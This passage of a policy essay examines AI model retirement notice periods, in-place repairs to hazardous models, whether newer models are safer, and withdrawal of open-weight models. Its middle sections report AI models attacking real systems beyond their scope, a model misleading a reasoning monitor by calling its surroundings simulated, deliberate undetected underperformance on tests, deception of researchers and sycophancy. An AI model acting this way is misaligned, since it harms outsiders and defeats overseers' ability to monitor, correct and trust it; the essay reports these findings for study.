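The automatic matching made many mistakes because a commit can mention a retired model for reasons other than migration. Two coders independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. False matches were more common among commits before the retirement date, so Kim corrected for them. The correction raised the share of migrations after that date from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

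Only 27% of late migrations came within a month of the retirement, and 55% came within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones, and experience didn't seem to help much. In the 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of migrations were late the first time and the same share were late in subsequent retirements, though those delays were shorter.

The late share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 66% for OpenAI's models and services. It was about 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, which closed in August 2026 after a year's notice. The table gives the shares for individual retirements, before correction for false matches.

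| Model or service | Notice (days) | Commits | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
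| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

### What the regression implies

Kim used logistic regression to estimate how the late share changes with the length of notice. It works with odds, here the number of late migrations for each on-time one. A late share of 89% means odds of 89 to 11, or about 8.1.

The regression coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice period is −1.36. Tripling the notice from 60 days to 180 raises that logarithm by about 1.10, which multiplies the odds of a late migration by e^(−1.36 × 1.10), or about 0.22. That leaves about 1.8 late migrations for each one on time, so 64% are late. With a year's notice, the same calculation gives 41%.

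If Kim's estimate is right, six months' notice would keep about a quarter of these developers from migrating late, but nearly two thirds would still miss the deadline, which gives some support to both sides of the dispute.

### How much rests on one service

The regression fits some retirements badly. The GPT-4 vision preview had 183 days' notice, for which the curve predicts a late share of about 64%, but the actual share was 97%. The Assistants API had a year's notice, and its late share was far below the predicted 41%.

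The Assistants API is also an unusual case, because it was an endpoint (a service that programs call) rather than a model. Developers had to rewrite code to leave it, instead of just changing a model name, and Kim suggests that this may itself have encouraged them to plan ahead. For OpenAI's other retirements in the table, 78% of the commits were late, compared with 86% for Anthropic's. The four retirements with about six months' notice had a combined late share of 81%. On those figures, tripling the notice from two months to six did very little to reduce late commits.

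Kim's standard error of 0.09 also overstates the regression's precision, because every commit about a given retirement has the same notice period. The roughly two thousand commits therefore provide only about a dozen separate tests of notice length. Kim also ranked 13 retirements by notice and by late share. The rank correlation was −0.53 (p = 0.06). If notice made no difference, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time.

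All the shorter notices in the table came from Anthropic and all the longer ones from OpenAI, so a difference between the two companies' customers could look like an effect of notice. Among Anthropic's own models, the one with the longest notice had the highest late share, though that share is based on only 53 commits. Longer notice probably helps somewhat, and a year may help a lot, but there is only weak evidence that six months is much better than two.

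### Late migrations and real failures

The coders classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a program in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying, such as deleting an old name from a menu. A late commit therefore doesn't prove that anything broke. If 82% of migrations were late and 40% of those were repairs, about a third of all migrations were repairs made after the deadline.

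The true figure could be higher than a third, because developers don't always describe the problem they are fixing. It could also be lower, because the coders found mentions of breakage in 42% of the Anthropic migrations made before the retirement date. Some of those failures must have had a cause other than retirement, unless the developers were describing failures they expected.

The coders found silent failures, like the breed identifier that always answered "Golden Retriever", in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%). One developer discovered that a program's AI analysis had been failing for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash. Other programs showed an apologetic chat message or an empty result instead of an error. Kim could count only the cases that somebody noticed and fixed, so the true rate is probably higher.

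The study also misses developers who abandoned their programs without fixing them, and those who upgraded early without naming the old model. It doesn't cover the private code of banks and hospitals either, which probably need long notice most. Most of the programs in the study were simple, and the typical simple one needed changes to two files and six added lines, so lack of time can't explain many of those delays. But a hospital whose tests take 90 days will be late with 60 days' notice, even if it starts immediately.

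### A date that moved

Developers may migrate steadily when they don't have a firm deadline, as they did when Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google first gave an "earliest" shutdown date, then set it for 31 March 2026, and finally moved it to 1 June. In Kim's data, developers moved off the model at a nearly constant rate of 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July, with no rush before either date and no jump in the week after the shutdown. By contrast, after Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Opus 4.1, fixes jumped to 25 times their earlier weekly rate.

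Kim says the postponement became known in early March and finds a small dip in migrations over the next four weeks. But Google had announced the June date on 18 February, so Kim's comparison starts about two weeks late. Some developers were unsure which date was correct. One who had been told 31 March asked in the Google forum thread *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date* whether the June date was an extension or a mistake.

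The steady rate could mean that people don't act on a deadline they expect to move, that the shutdown was gradual, or that few of these projects depended heavily on the model. Kim couldn't tell which. When Kim added Google to the regression and treated its early date as a year's notice, the coefficient weakened to −0.95. With that coefficient, lengthening notice from 60 days to 180 would cut the late share from 89% to 74%, rather than to 64%.

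### Why warnings don't reach the people who need them

Developers ignored deprecation notices before language models existed. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (2020) cites earlier research on Java projects in which 53% of the changes examined drew a reaction from only 5% of the programs using the code. Ignoring a notice about a software library is often harmless, so developers used to doing so may not expect a hosted model to stop working.

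*An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (2024) reports that users of Python packages said they preferred emails and automatic warnings, which save them from having to check for themselves. But emails about models don't reach everyone. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to look up retirement dates rather than rely on email. Customers of a reseller may also hear much later than the developer's own customers. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* generally gives 14 days' notice, though it has separate terms for commercial models such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

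Emails can also be wrong or confusing. OpenAI's email about its large retirements of July and October 2026 listed a model that wasn't being retired, according to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum. The email also named the alias gpt-4-turbo without making clear whether the snapshot behind it would be retired too. In June 2025, an email about GPT-4.5's removal from the API alarmed developers, although OpenAI told VentureBeat that it was only a scheduled reminder (*OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API*). Many had probably missed or forgotten the original announcement.

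Kim recommends putting warnings in the software itself, where they would reach the running program. Anthropic already does this in its Python library, which developers use to send requests to Claude. Tests in Debian's *test_messages.py* check that the library issues a warning for each deprecated model on its list. Yet Anthropic had the highest late share of the three providers. One likely reason is that the list is part of the library, so a program with an old copy won't warn about recent deprecations. Python also hides this type of warning by default in much of a program's code.

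Even when a warning appears, the person who sees it may not be able to act on it. A student on an online course saw the warning for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had to ask which model to use instead, in the thread *Which models should we switch to since current model gives message*, because only the staff could update the course's notebooks.

Longer notice doesn't necessarily prevent breakage. In April 2023, the widely used Python library urllib3 started warning that it would remove two functions. Its maintainers removed them in December 2025 but had to restore them within days because major programs still depended on them (Willison, 2025, *Deprecations via warnings don't work for Python libraries*).

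Oracle's cloud service avoids the problem of old libraries by putting the retirement date in a header on every reply from a deprecated model, according to *Get notified about model retirement dates in OCI Generative AI* (Oracle, 2025). Someone still has to write code that checks for the header and sends an alert.

Failed requests are much harder to miss than emails. In July 2026 Gemini 2.5 Flash briefly returned "no longer available" errors, months before its listed shutdown date. Developers filled the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* with reports of outages before the model came back. Google apparently hadn't intended the errors, but the response suggests why short scheduled outages, long used for other software, might reach more people than another email. The jump in fixes after Anthropic's retirements also suggests this.

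Some developers know when a model will be shut down but still wait to switch. In *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, a developer who used Google's cheap models to extract text from documents listed each model's shutdown date and asked for more time or an equally cheap successor. Longer notice helps this developer only if a suitable replacement arrives before the notice period ends.

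### Weighing breakage against exposure

The safety cost of notice is easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose a hazardous model does h dollars of harm a day and its provider gives n days' notice. Breakage would cost B dollars if every customer moved late, and L(n) is the share who do. The total cost is then:

C(n) = h × n + B × L(n)

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that B is $10 million, that a mild hazard does $10,000 of harm a day and that a severe one does $200,000. The late share follows Kim's regression, starting from 89% at 60 days.

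| Notice | Late share | Total cost, mild hazard | Total cost, severe hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 30 days | 95% | $9.8 million | $15.5 million |
| 60 days | 89% | $9.5 million | $20.9 million |
| 180 days | 64% | $8.2 million | $42.4 million |
| 365 days | 41% | $7.7 million | $77.1 million |

The cheapest notice period is about eleven months for the mild hazard and zero for the severe one. The result for the severe hazard hardly depends on Kim's data. That hazard causes $200,000 of harm a day, so after 50 days the harm equals the $10 million cost of immediate withdrawal. Any longer notice would cost more than immediate withdrawal, even if it prevented all the breakage.

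With these numbers, 60 days is never the best notice period. If the hazard does more than about $20,000 of harm a day, the provider should withdraw the model immediately, and if it does less, the provider should give at least four months' notice. This is because the harm continues during the notice period, and on Kim's curve a few weeks' notice prevents very little breakage. However, the table of retirements has no notice shorter than 60 days, so that part of the curve is guesswork.

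The answer for the mild hazard is also sensitive to the late share at six months. If that share were 81%, as it was for the four retirements with about that much notice, six months' notice would cost $9.9 million, more than the $9.5 million for 60 days. Advocates of long notice for models with mild hazards therefore rely on the weakest part of Kim's evidence.

The model also assumes that the harm stays the same throughout the notice period. It could fall as customers leave, or rise if attackers learn from the announcement about a weakness they can still exploit. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical version's share of revenue on the marketplace OpenRouter was 2.5% of its peak when the retirement was announced and about 1% at shutdown. But the marketplace's paid revenue nearly tripled in that time, so actual use may hardly have fallen.

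h should include only the harm that withdrawal would prevent. If the replacement has the same flaw, or attackers can easily switch to another company's model, h may be close to zero even for an alarming hazard. For a routine retirement with no known hazard, the daily cost is mainly the expense of running the model.

A provider can also reduce breakage by redirecting requests from a retired model to another one. Databricks, which resells Google's models, began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 19 November 2026, at the same price, according to its *Retired models policy*. In an emergency, a redirect like this could take a hazardous model out of use immediately without making every request fail. The quality of the answers might change, but many customers would prefer that to an outage. Those who can't accept an untested model should be able to choose an error instead.

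Providers may have little commercial reason to get this balance right. Only 8% of the migrations Kim examined went to another company's model, and developers who reported a failure were no more likely to switch. Kim concludes that providers would lose few customers by giving longer notice, but the same finding means that they lose few by giving short notice.

### What would settle the question

Providers already have much better data than GitHub can offer. They can count the accounts still using a model on each day of the notice period and the requests that fail after it ends. If a provider published those figures, readers could see how many working programs broke and how much traffic they carried. Finding out what the failures cost would still require a survey of customers.

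The best test would be an experiment in which a provider sets a retirement date, then tells a random half of its customers six months ahead and the other half two months ahead. Both groups would lose the same model on the same day, so any difference in late migration would be due to the notice, provided that word didn't spread between them. The provider could test warnings in replies and short planned outages in the same way. No customer would need to get less notice than the provider had promised.

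Researchers could make some useful comparisons without an experiment. In 2024 Anthropic promised at least six months' notice for most models, but by August 2025 it was giving 76 days. Comparing migrations before and after the change would avoid comparing one company's customers with another's. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and three for GPT-4.1, which shut down within five weeks of each other. The models differ in age and use, but by the spring researchers should be able to see whether GPT-5's users moved off it with more time to spare.

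None of this would show how much harm each day of notice does. To measure that, providers would have to record incidents by model version and estimate how many a replacement would have prevented. It is also unknown whether customers move faster when they learn that a model is dangerous, because none of the retirements in Kim's main comparison was announced as a response to a hazard.

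## Can a hazard be repaired without replacing the model?

A provider that can repair a hazardous model in place doesn't have to choose between exposing people to the hazard during a notice period and breaking their programs by withdrawing the model immediately. Suppliers of long-term support software rarely face that choice, because they can often backport a fix of a few lines.

Engineers can't patch a model's weights the way they patch software. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and most of them contribute to many different answers, so training a model to stop doing one thing can change how it does others. But a provider can change the filters, instructions and tools around the weights. Software-style support therefore suits models to the extent that providers can fix hazards without changing the weights.

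### Repairs around the weights

An updated safety classifier usually disrupts users least, because the model answers every request the classifier lets through as it did before. Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5 this way in June 2026, after the export-control directive forced it to suspend the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

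However, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Some of these errors are deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but look a little like dangerous ones. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Even a small error rate can affect many people, because almost all requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every million coding requests come from attackers, and that a stricter classifier stops 99 of them but also blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would block about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for each attack it stopped. That trade-off is worthwhile if the attacks could shut down a hospital, but not if they would only turn up minor flaws that other tools can find.

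Classifiers can also stop some reckless agents. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and the exercises ran without the usual classifiers. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst one, because Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor.

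Sycophancy is harder to filter than requests for attack code, which a classifier can recognise. A single warm, approving answer looks harmless, and the damage may build up over weeks of conversation.

A provider can also change the model's instructions. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation, and the provider can edit it without retraining the model. OpenAI did this late on 27 April 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o too flattering and while engineers needed time for a fuller repair. The new instructions apply to every conversation, so they can worsen answers to requests that have nothing to do with the hazard.

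This repair works only if the model follows the instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has unusually direct evidence on whether a model does so. During one of its security exercises in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider.

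With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit ban was much more effective than the information, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for a hazard this serious. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such a ban would often be in the system prompt or the user's request instead, where a model may well follow it more reliably.

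New instructions can have side effects too. Casey and colleagues used an automatic tool to rewrite the prompt of Verint's question-answering system for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model. One rewritten prompt raised accuracy by about eight percentage points on Verint's own questions but did not clearly raise it on a public set. The system also answered "I don't know" more often on both sets with that prompt.

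Rerouting is more noticeable, because another model answers some requests. Anthropic combined it with Fable 5's new classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A programmer whose innocent question is blocked therefore gets a weaker model's answer rather than a refusal, and an attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 will provide. This did little to protect against the reported technique, since Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, but it matters for requests that only Fable 5 could fulfil. Rerouting works better for people who want a task done than for those who chose a model for its manner, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

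If none of this works, the provider can remove the feature that causes the harm. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, after the app had produced historically absurd ones, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Users could still chat with Gemini and generate other kinds of pictures. About six months later Google restored the feature with a new image model, at first for some paying customers. Removing the feature contained the problem quickly, but the lasting repair required new weights. A provider could similarly take away an agent's web access or its permission to delete files, which would make the agent safer but leave many customers with no use for it.

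### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI finished releasing its faulty GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI edited the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

In an explanation published on 2 May, OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. The changes were meant to make the model more helpful, but they also altered how it treated people in distress. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version did well in the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial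 seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway.

Rolling back the update worked because the fault was only days old and OpenAI still had the previous weights ready to use. Few people had built anything that depended on the update. A provider that rolled back a year after a release would break its customers' programs much as a retirement does.

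Restoring an earlier version of a model can't remove a hazard that both versions share. Adam Raine, whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update that OpenAI later reversed. If his parents' allegations are right, the version that OpenAI restored was dangerous as well.

### Retraining

When a hazard has been in the weights from the start, the provider may have to retrain the model. Anthropic's work after the security incidents illustrates how imprecise this is. The company wanted to reduce what it calls biased reasoning, a model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. It searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series but found no definitive cause. However, more alignment training, which is meant to teach a model to behave as its developer wants, reduced biased reasoning on a test that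 Anthropic had kept out of training.

A programmer who repairs a software fault normally knows which lines caused it and can check that they are gone. Anthropic seems to have made this behaviour rarer without knowing what caused it, which makes it harder to predict when the behaviour might return.

For a customer, a retrained model is a new model that needs testing again, even if the provider keeps the old name. Long-term support (LTS) normally includes a promise to keep a service safe and a promise to keep its behaviour fixed, and replacing the weights is compatible only with the first.

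### Whether the newer model is safer

Providers often cite safety as a reason for moving users to a newer model. Several tests from 2026 compared successive models on the same measures, and the newer models usually did better.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The only solution lay outside the permitted scope, so a model that stayed within scope had to give up. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. They are much less likely to attack outsiders, but they still have the hazard.

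The investigation that AISI (2026) published in October supports the same conclusion. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often reasoned that someone might be testing them. In the replay, Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks. The other six models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Opus 5.5's improvement may partly reflect its greater awareness that the test was about its behaviour, because models that mention this generally don't attack. If so, Opus 5.5 might behave worse in real use than it did in the replay. Anthropic's comparison could err in the opposite direction. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might be more careful with real targets. However, Mythos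 5 mistakenly described the real internet as simulated.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. It was also much harder to jailbreak and less likely to lose data or make unauthorised purchases. But it was harder to monitor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating details in it. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

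Astra did worse in a later test by AISI. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block such attacks, so the result describes the model rather than the product customers use. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because a model can behave better across thousands of ordinary coding tasks and worse in a security exercise. Most customers would care more about OpenAI's result, but a company that uses AI to test its own defences would care more about AISI's.

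Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had regressed on safety. The new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI caught these problems before release, but the case shows that newer training doesn't reliably produce a safer model. It also suggests that comparing only released models overstates how often new training improves safety, because developers hold back some of the candidates that do badly.

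OpenAI could presumably have trained GPT-6.1 Astra further until it passed the tests it had failed. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on such tests doesn't necessarily address the underlying problem. He wants evidence that an improvement holds beyond those tests, and independent oversight of such decisions.

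### Equal scores, different mistakes

A safety score is an average, so two models with the same score can fail on different messages. Suppose a developer gives an old model and its replacement the same 100 messages from people in distress, and each answers 90 of them safely. If the old model fails on ten messages about medicines and the new one on ten about eating disorders, they differ on 20 of the 100. Replacing the old model would then help a pharmacy's customers but endanger the users of an app for teenagers, even though the score stayed at 90%.

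More generally, if both models score p, and p is at least one half, the share of items on which they differ can range from 0 to 2(1 − p). If their mistakes were unrelated, that share would be about 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for two models that score 90%.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), which analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions, found that models with similar total scores can answer different questions correctly. One reason is that some models do better when the right answer is, for example, "Yes" than when it is "No". A model that leans towards "Yes" can therefore get almost the same total as one that leans towards "No".

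Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much performance on individual questions changes without showing up in the total score when customers upgrade. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the requests. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the change was statistically significant and the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points, for example from 45 correct answers out of 50 to 30. When they randomly shuffled the answers between the two models being compared, no question met this standard, so the results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

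| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
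| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade did reliably worse than its predecessor on some questions, even when the average score rose. The losses can also be concentrated in one subject. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on knowledge overall but 3.2 points lower on the 57 medical questions, though GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than both on those questions.

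These shares are probably higher than a typical customer would see. Xu and Wu chose sets of questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, because a question that every model always answers correctly can't reveal a change. They didn't test safety, but GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that it follows a similar pattern, since safety improved on most measures and got worse on others.

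Much of the damage was to formatting. The 3.9-point drop in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu scored the same answers more leniently. A person might not notice a missing bracket or an extra heading, but a program that expects an exact format may fail. Tripathi and colleagues report that Tursio, the company-data search tool, had this problem when its software couldn't read answers from GPT-4.5-preview.

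GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely than GPT-4 did and infers less about what the developer meant. This also caused problems for Tursio, though most developers would call it an improvement. When asked for a trend "over time", the new model no longer put the results in date order unless the prompt required it. Tursio's engineers had to write out rules that the old model had inferred. They also decided that their existing tests were too narrow for future upgrades and built a set of 110 questions based on what customers had asked.

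Verint's migration from Claude 3 Haiku shows how much the choice of replacement matters. On the company's own questions, Casey and colleagues estimated that Amazon's Nova Micro was about nine percentage points less accurate than the old model, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was about 13 points more accurate. Verint's main choice, Qwen3-32B, answered "I don't know" to about 3% of those questions, compared with 12% for the old model. Most of its gain in accuracy seems to have come from questions that the old model had declined to answer. Declining less often is welcome in a customer-service tool, but it would need careful checking in a medical one.

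A customer who runs each test once will miss many of these changes. Xu and Wu picked one answer at random from each set of 50 to see what such a customer would have found. Across all their comparisons, including the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, performance on a question got reliably worse in 202 cases. The single answers went from right to wrong in only 87 of those cases. They also went from right to wrong in 88 cases where performance had not become reliably worse.

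Researchers call a change from right to wrong a "negative flip", and such flips seem hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals that are available while a model runs and found none that works for every kind of task. Customers therefore have to repeat their tests on the questions that matter most to them, ideally several times each.

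Developers may be able to prevent some negative flips during training. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of them when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. It describes an adapter, a small trained addition to a model, that makes the new version more consistent with its predecessor on a particular task. In tests on open-weight models such as Llama 2, the adapter reduced negative flips while keeping most of the improvement in accuracy. A provider offering long-term support could try the same approach with safety, training each successor to keep the old model's safe answers and correct its dangerous ones.

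## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

A safer successor helps only if people stop using the old model, and the developer of an open-weight model can't make them stop. Deleting the old model achieves much less than retiring a hosted one, because other people already have copies of the files.

### What happens when a developer deletes a model

Suppose a company publishes a speech model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Three weeks later it deletes the model because criminals are using it to imitate people's voices. Anyone who tries to download the model from the company's page now gets an error, but most other things stay as they were:

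1. People who have already downloaded the weights can go on using them, and any of them can upload the files to a new page.
2. Compressed versions stay online. To fit a model onto a laptop, volunteers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size at some cost in quality. They publish the result on their own pages, which the company can't delete.
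3. Fine-tuned descendants stay online too. Someone who trained the model further to speak Welsh has a new set of weights under a new name, probably with the same weaknesses as the original.
4. Cloud companies that host the model keep serving it until they decide to stop.
5. If the company publishes a repaired model, only people who choose to install it benefit. The maker of the Welsh version would have to repeat the training on the repaired weights, and the criminals have no reason to bother.

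One person with a copy of a deleted model can put it back online. If 1,000 people have downloaded the model and each has an independent 1% chance of re-uploading it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. With 100 downloads, it is still 63%. Deleting a model within hours therefore helps only if hardly anyone has downloaded it.

Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. If the attackers probed the closed models directly, the providers might notice.

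### Four attempts at withdrawal

Developers have tried to take back open models several times, for quite different reasons.

| Model | What the developer removed | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | The weights, hours after release | Re-uploaded copies and at least one commercial host |
| VibeVoice, September 2025 | The largest speech model and the code for running it | Copies of both, compressed versions and a smaller official model |
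| Gemma, autumn 2025 | Access through Google's AI Studio website | The API and all the downloadable weights |
| Mage-Flow, summer 2026 | The weights on Hugging Face | Microsoft's code, an exact copy of the weights and compressed versions |

Microsoft researchers deleted WizardLM-2 because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The team apologised and said it was completing the test quickly, in a post quoted by Android Authority. By then several people had put the model back on GitHub and Hugging Face. The hosting company OctoAI was already running it for customers and published its own findings in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, so the failed withdrawal may have done no harm.

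VibeVoice is a better test because Microsoft was responding to actual misuse. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of speech in up to four voices. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025 and removed the code eleven days later. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that the company had found people using the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". An unofficial backup, also titled *VibeVoice* (2025), records that Microsoft had deleted the largest version, with about 7 billion parameters, the day before it removed the code. The backup's maker had saved the code two days earlier and had also copied the weights.

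Other people have since copied the withdrawn model and made it easier to use. Vladiussion's *VibeVoice* is a copy of another user's copy. Gafiatulin's *VibeVoice CoreAI* compresses the large model so that it runs on a Mac, and AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* restores the missing code alongside the weights. Microsoft still links to the weights of a smaller version. Microsoft originally said that it would keep the project closed until it was confident that misuse was "no longer possible", but nobody could meet that condition for a model already on other people's computers.

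Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, a website where anyone could type questions to it, in response to a complaint from Senator Marsha Blackburn that the model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for answering factual questions. Developers could still use the model through the API or download it. The restriction may have been reasonable, since a member of the public is more likely than a developer to believe a false answer, but the model could still produce the same accusation.

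The 2026 case is harder to interpret. Mage-Flow is a Microsoft model that generates and edits images. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* offers an unmodified copy downloaded around 30 July, before the original disappeared from Hugging Face. M-vdBerg, who has no connection with Microsoft, gives no reason for the removal, which may have had nothing to do with a hazard. The code was still on GitHub. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* offers the model repackaged for a popular image-making program, including a compressed version. A third source, also titled *Mage-Flow*, reproduces the project's description and list of models.

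Microsoft had released both VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files. Microsoft would therefore struggle to use copyright to get the copies removed. M-vdBerg offers, as a courtesy, to take down the Mage-Flow copy if a rights holder asks.

Little is known about how many people use withdrawn models. Vladiussion's copy of VibeVoice had three downloads in the month before its page was saved, but people could get the same weights elsewhere, and Hugging Face wasn't counting downloads of M-vdBerg's copy. Figures for superseded models are hardly better. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. The other five must have been older, or smaller and more specialised. Download counts also miss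 copies that people downloaded years ago and still run. Withdrawal probably reduced the use of VibeVoice, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

### What happened to withdrawn datasets

Researchers have studied withdrawn datasets more closely than withdrawn models. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. The creators of two of these, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Researchers kept using both, partly because copies and edited versions remained available. Models that others had trained on the images also stayed in circulation.

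These users were mostly academics, with reputations to protect and no wish to hurt anyone. If withdrawal didn't stop them, it is unlikely to stop people who want a model because it is dangerous. But some of the academics may not have known about the withdrawal, and better information could have reached them.

In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022), Luccioni and colleagues proposed a procedure for withdrawing datasets, having found several that still circulated after withdrawal. Creators would explain why they were withdrawing a dataset and what its users should do, and a central archive would track withdrawals. Journals and conferences would check whether new papers relied on withdrawn data, which could work because researchers need to publish. The nearest equivalent for models is a large customer or a regulator that asks a company which model it uses.

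### Deciding before release

Developers arguably have to make the important decision before they publish the weights. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a developer that has published them can no longer update safety filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a user or shut the model down. A developer that starts with a hosted model keeps these controls and can still release the weights later.

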